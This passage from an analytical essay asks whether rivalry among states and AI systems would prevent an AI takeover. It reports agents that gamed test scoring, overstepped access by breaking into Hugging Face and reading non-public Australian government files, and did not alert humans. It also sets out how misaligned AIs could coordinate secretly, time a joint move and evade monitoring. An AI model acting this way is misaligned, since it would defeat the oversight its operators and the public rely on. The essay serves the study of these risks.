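But the socialists were citizens, with families and voters who wanted their country defended. An AI might have no such attachment to the state it served, and it could publicly support a war while secretly working against it. The socialists also ran out of time. Their leaders met in Brussels at the end of July and called a congress in Paris for 9 August, but the war began before the congress could meet. AI systems that could reach each other might agree on a plan in minutes.

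### Whether rivalry protects people

Rivalry gives AIs a reason to report one another's plots. If one AI came close to taking over, the others would have reason to help humans stop it, since they would lose too. People might keep control for some time because all the other AIs would oppose whichever one was strongest.

A competing AI gains from false accusations as well as true ones. If 5% of foreign systems are plotting against their governments, and a rival AI reports 80% of the real plots but also accuses 20% of the innocent systems, only about 17% of its accusations are true. A government warned by an enemy's AI would probably treat the warning as an attempt to make it switch off its own defences. An AI could also provoke a competitor into a limited attack, so that frightened governments would restrict new AI systems while continuing to trust the AI that arranged the attack.

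The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would be safer in a world with many powerful AIs than in one where a single AI had won. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner will probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of a large population will be on humanity's side. Humans could also have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do today.

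This reasoning depends on how independent the systems are. If 20 AIs each have a separate 10% chance of being aligned, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. If a common cause makes them all aligned or all misaligned, the chance is still 10%, however many there are. If they are all misaligned, rivalry between them might still delay a takeover, but none would be protecting people for their own sake.

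A second AI also has to be ready in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the time the first AI needs to prepare an attack, the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and the lag between them. The first wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three, a second AI that is 15 days behind the first will have its defence ready on day 18 and survive. If it is 60 days behind and the attack takes six days, it cannot defend itself in time. China's estimated lag is six and a half months, so a Chinese system could not stop an American one that needed less time than that to prepare an attack, unless China caught up, perhaps by stealing the American model.

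Even a balance that prevented any AI from winning could be disastrous for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humans might become the equivalent of civilian casualties in a long war between AIs, though they think a world with many AIs is probably safer. The danger is greatest if the AIs fight through the states they serve, because each would have an army and the trust of a frightened government. An AI that could survive with only its data centres, power stations and factories could recommend a war that its government would reject if it knew how many people would die.

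## Acting in many countries at once, and what an unaffected state could do

The many-states reply holds only if misaligned systems turn on their governments at about the same time, whether they are allies or rivals. If they act months apart, each state that loses control is a warning to the rest. The systems could agree on a plan, or a shared shock, such as a war or a vast cyberattack, could cause them all to turn at once without one.

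### What a secret plan would need

To plan a joint action, AI systems in different countries need a way to communicate, a shared time to act, and secrecy. Communication is hardest between the systems that matter most, because armies often keep command networks off the internet. A system on such a network might still read foreign documents, receive software updates or advise people who meet the other side. But these routes are slow and mostly one-way, and two systems cannot agree on a plan without replies from each other.

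Once the AI systems had a way to communicate, they could agree on a date. Without one, they might treat a public event as the signal. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Two AI systems that followed the news might each expect the other to act when a war broke out over Taiwan. But a financial crash or a continental blackout might seem just as obvious a time to act, and a system that picked a different event from the other would act alone.

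Secrecy gets harder with every new member. If humans independently expose each participating system with probability *e*, the chance that a plan with *n* members stays hidden is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 5%, the plan has a 90% chance of staying hidden with two systems, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty. These figures treat 5% as the risk over the plan's full duration. If 5% were the monthly risk, a plan in which ten systems waited six months would have less than a 5% chance of staying hidden.

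But exposures may not be independent, because governments might monitor their systems with similar tools that have the same blind spot. Suppose the tools have a 50% chance of catching nothing, and otherwise have a 10% chance of catching each system. Each system's overall risk of being caught is still 5%, but a plan involving twenty systems now stays hidden 56% of the time.

Dependence between the systems can also help humans, since a message log found in one country may identify systems in others. But the discovery would give the remaining systems a reason to act at once, before anyone came looking for them. If it came too late, it could start a takeover.

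Hubinger expected few early warnings from deceptive systems that share goals, because they could all wait for the best moment. Shah disagreed, pointing out that a system might be too incompetent to hide its plans, that one facing replacement might gamble on a plan it expected to fail, and that researchers might demonstrate the problem first. Any of these could expose a plan involving systems in a dozen states, even if only one of those systems was incompetent or facing replacement.

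### The attack on Hugging Face

The best real example of AI agents organising themselves is from July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

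OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages on the main board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how OpenAI scored the tests, so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not do.

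The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. They made rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions and often seemed to follow them sensibly, but coordination sometimes broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work or posted under the wrong name. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. By then all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply.

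No agent alerted a human. In the 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it, although many had noted that the attack was outside their task. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 5% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so is practically zero, so the agents evidently shared a reluctance to report.

The agents were discovered because of the mess they made. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had detected earlier agents doing much the same on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, heavy traffic from agents crashed the service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. New agents were exchanging messages again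 the next day.

This is weak evidence that AI systems would cooperate across developers and borders. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They had similar tasks, used the same service and lost nothing when another agent succeeded. They may also have learned to collaborate in training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to do so in some cases, and OpenAI says the internal model was trained during a period when agents had an earlier message board. American and Chinese command systems, by contrast, would have separate networks, different training and orders to defeat each other.

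The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. METR warns that the model's interpretations may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated or be too charitable about their conduct.

The attack is better evidence about what could happen inside one company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026). She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work, while governments and armies came to depend on the company's products. She notes that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they easily could have.

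On this route, one supplier would already serve many states, so the systems would not have to find each other across borders. But a group that controlled OpenAI would have no presence in a Chinese army that ran Chinese models. It would have taken over many customers at once but would still face a rival outside its reach, so the scaling objection applies here too.

### A cascade that nobody planned

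In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how automated systems could fail together without a plan. In his account, developers search through huge numbers of strategies during training and keep the ones that score well. Some of these strategies may aim at gaining influence, including control of money or weapons, and they would also score well because good performance is an effective way to gain influence.

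At first, such systems are useful and look harmless, though occasionally one fails in public. An automated company might run off with its money, or a police system might seize resources to stop people from shutting it down. People fix each fault and keep automating. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to change course.

Eventually, society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Until then, an influence-seeking system gains most by behaving well, but afterwards it may gain more by seizing what it can during a breakdown. Each system can work this out without communicating with the others.

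Then a shock arrives, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong and make the disruption worse. Other systems face conditions unlike anything in their training and also fail. Frightened people make further mistakes. After the breakdown, humans are left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot remove.

How far such a cascade spreads depends on how many further failures each failure causes. Call the average *R*. If *R* is below 1, a shock that starts *k* failures leads on average to a total of

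*k* / (1 − *R*)

Five initial failures become 25 if *R* is 0.8 and 100 if *R* is 0.95. If *R* is above 1, the cascade can spread to every connected system. Two countries with few links between their networks might have a high *R* within each country and a low *R* between them, so a cascade could cripple one country and leave the other functioning. War is the most dangerous shock because it strikes both countries at once and because each side's automated actions create emergencies for the other.

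Computers in many countries have already failed together by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Most organisations recovered within days, since the crashed machines did not interfere with repairs.

### Control or only damage

A cascade ends in AI control only if some of the systems try to keep power afterwards and people cannot take it back. Systems that share only bad habits would not try to keep power. Christiano says the main difference between his scenario and an ordinary disaster is that influence-seeking systems survive.

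One reader of the essay doubted that such systems would want a catastrophe, because the most influential ones would have the most to lose and so would have reason to police each other. The reader compared them to world leaders. If every leader launched a coup at once, their countries might never recover, but this is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate and make binding commitments. Another reader replied that strong coordination is unnecessary, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power as central authority collapsed. The second reader thought that today's leaders refrain from coups because they would gain little they do not already have.

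The comparison with China's warlords partly supports the many-states reply and partly weakens it. The warlords broke up the state without a common plan, but they spent years fighting one another until the Nationalists nominally reunified the country in 1928. A cascade could likewise remove the need for a channel and for secrecy, but it would leave each AI system with whatever it had seized. In the worst case, humans would lose control to several hostile powers at once, though in a better case some of those powers would need human help against the others.

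Control could also be lost without a visible disaster. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated systems. This would have to happen in every important capital before any government warned the others.

### What one unaffected state could do

A takeover would only have to disable the states that could undo it. If those were all nine nuclear powers, and each had an independent 90% chance of being disabled, the chance of disabling all of them would be 39%. At 99% each, it would be 91%. A flaw shared across their AI systems would raise these probabilities, but a single country that kept AI out of its nuclear command could lower them again.

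Suppose France were the only nuclear power still under human control. It had an estimated 290 warheads at the start of 2025, enough to destroy the largest computing sites and much of the electricity supply in several countries. That is far too few to hit each of the more than 5,000 data centres in the United States, although advanced AI runs in only some of them. Many of the targets are also near cities, so strikes could kill people who had just lost control of their own governments. If misaligned systems controlled American or Russian missiles, they could strike back.

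France could therefore deter an attack on itself more easily than it could free anyone else. Its threats would have some effect because AI systems need electricity, spare parts and chip factories, all of which depend on people for now. They would have less effect on a system with copies hidden around the world.

Nuclear forces at sea are hard to disable, but false messages could easily confuse them. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter does not depend on any AI system, but it would be of little use if a misaligned system were writing messages that looked like normal transmissions from London.

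The result might be a divided world. A reader of Christiano's essay imagines that AI systems rule the United States and China, humans keep control of Japan and its robot army, and both kinds of state last indefinitely. AI systems would not have subdued all of humanity, but they would rule a large part of it.

The division might not last, either. Christiano expects states that hold back on AI to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily. A country that was safe because it used little AI might find after some years that its opponents could track its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Until then, its nuclear weapons would give it time to build AI it could trust, or to help people elsewhere regain control.

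A state with much of the world's computing power could do more. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much as China, so misaligned systems that captured China but not the United States would hold about 6% of the two countries' total. Unaffected American systems could outnumber them, search for copies of them abroad and help other governments repair their networks. If China were the unaffected state, it would have nuclear weapons but only that 6%, which would put it in much the same position as France. Either country would first have to be sure that its own systems were sound, and a government that switched them all off to be safe would lose most of its advantage.

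The revolutions of 1848 broke out within about three months in Palermo, Paris, Vienna, Berlin, Milan and many other cities. The rebels had no central plan, but they shared grievances, had suffered the same failed harvests and had heard the news from Paris. Most of the risings had failed by the end of 1849. The rebels often wanted incompatible things, and Croatian troops fought Hungarian revolutionaries for the Austrian emperor. Russia, which had no revolution of its own, sent nearly 200,000 soldiers to help Austria crush the Hungarians.

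Misaligned AI systems would have advantages that the rebels lacked. The old governments kept most of their armies and had more than a year to recover, whereas an AI system inside military communications could prevent an army from receiving its orders. But Russia's intervention in 1849 shows how much one unaffected power can do if it knows what is happening and can still act.

### Different systems in different states

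Countries could make a joint failure less likely by using different AI systems, but having more systems makes it more likely that at least one fails. For example, suppose any given system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. Three blocs of states could all use one system, or each could use its own, with independent risks.

| What it takes to cause a global disaster | One shared system | Three different systems |
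|---|---|---|
| Failure in any one bloc | 10% | 27.1% |
| Failure in at least two blocs | 10% | 2.8% |
| Failure in all three blocs | 10% | 0.1% |

Diversity nearly triples the risk if a single misaligned system could conquer the world from one bloc, but it makes a takeover a hundred times less likely if the takeover needs all three blocs. The value of diversity therefore depends on the scaling objection. The more the other states can do after one state falls, the more they gain by running a different system.

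The comparison should also include smaller disasters. On average, 0.3 blocs lose control under either arrangement. If the harm from one or two failures is proportional to their number, three different systems are better whenever all three blocs losing control is more than three times as bad as one losing control. It almost certainly is, because a bloc that lost control alone could get help from outside, which would not be possible if all three had.

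Real systems would not be fully independent, for the same reasons that rival developers' models could share a flaw. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that when several safety techniques are used together so that one still works if another fails, the protection depends on how far they fail in the same circumstances. A government that ran its own model but checked it with a monitor bought from a rival's supplier would have less variety than it thought.

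Separation largely protected China from the CrowdStrike failure, because few Chinese organisations used the company's software. China had been replacing foreign technology because it distrusted the suppliers, not to protect the world from a common fault. The same distrust drives countries to race each other, and a race could make every developer more careless, which would raise the 10% in the table for all of them. A shared system that several countries had tested thoroughly could then be safer than separate ones, at least where one failure would be enough for a disaster.

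States can also get some variety without building a rival model, by keeping radios, paper procedures and trained staff. A flaw in a model cannot spread to these, and they would let an army or a power grid work for a time without AI.

### How fast a warning crosses a border

Unaffected states can help only if they find out in time. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health data portal. The government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, even though Australia is a close American ally and neither country had a military reason to keep the incident secret.

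News of the Hugging Face attack travelled faster, but not fast enough to stop a week-long takeover. The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Both companies are American, and each had some of the evidence.

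The United States and China still lack most of what they would need to warn each other of an AI emergency. The two governments first discussed an emergency channel for AI in 2023. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated it as an academic matter and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel in the spring of 2026.

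On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The announcement gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that it also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

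In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks had begun and the countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed". No public report from that time describes either country using it.

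Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for a channel between the US and China to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff to the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Such a rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but only after OpenAI had noticed it.

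Governments would least want to report the incidents that matter most here. A state that admitted its command system had turned against it would be telling its rival that it might be unable to defend itself. The rival might suspect a trick, just as it might distrust an enemy AI's accusations against its own AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as traps. A warning that amounts to "switch off your military AI" would sound much like a trap.

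A government's response would also depend on what it could do without the system. If its army could manage its communications for a week without AI, it could switch the system off and examine it even if the warning was doubtful. Otherwise, it would be tempted to wait for proof, even though the system gathering that proof might itself be misaligned.
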